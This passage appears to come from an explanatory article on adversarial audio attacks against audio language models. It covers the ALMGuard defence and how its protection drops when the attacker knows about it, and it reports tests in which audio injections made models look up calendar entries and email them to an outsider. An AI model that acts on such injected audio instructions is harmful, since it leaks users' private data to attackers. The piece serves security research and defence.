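The 4.6% that the abstract gives as the average success rate of advanced attacks is the figure for AdvWave alone. The defence is strongest against optimised sound. Plain noise also helps against it, but the effect varies widely between models. Noise cut AdvWave's success from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on Llama-Omni.

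ALMGuard loses most of its benefit when the attacker knows about it. When Jin and colleagues included ALMGuard's pattern in the search for AdvWave's perturbation on Llama-Omni, the attack succeeded about 66% of the time, only 11.9 percentage points less than on the undefended model. It had succeeded 2.9% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence. The other defences did slightly worse in the same test, with attack success rates above 70%.

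Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that low risk on the training examples implies low risk on new attacks. The proof assumes that the defender fixes the pattern before seeing the examples and that the examples are a random sample of the attacks the model will face. But the researchers optimised the pattern on those examples, and a new kind of attack is not a random draw from the old ones.

ALMGuard's evaluation did not include a convolutional attack. ALMGuard might disturb AudioHijack's perturbation by changing the spectrogram, but it mainly makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. This helps little when the attacker's instruction looks harmless, such as a request for a web search, and not at all when the attacker wants the model to refuse.

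### Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, according to Futurism. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said their tests used controlled, direct interactions with the model. It said that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection.

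The reply does not dispute the results, and it leaves much of the work to those developers. In one test, Chen and colleagues tried to make three models look up calendar entries and email them to an outsider. This worked 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending. Developers could stop many such attacks by making their applications always ask for confirmation, without having to detect anything in the audio. This would not protect users from a false statement or a malicious link in the model's answer.
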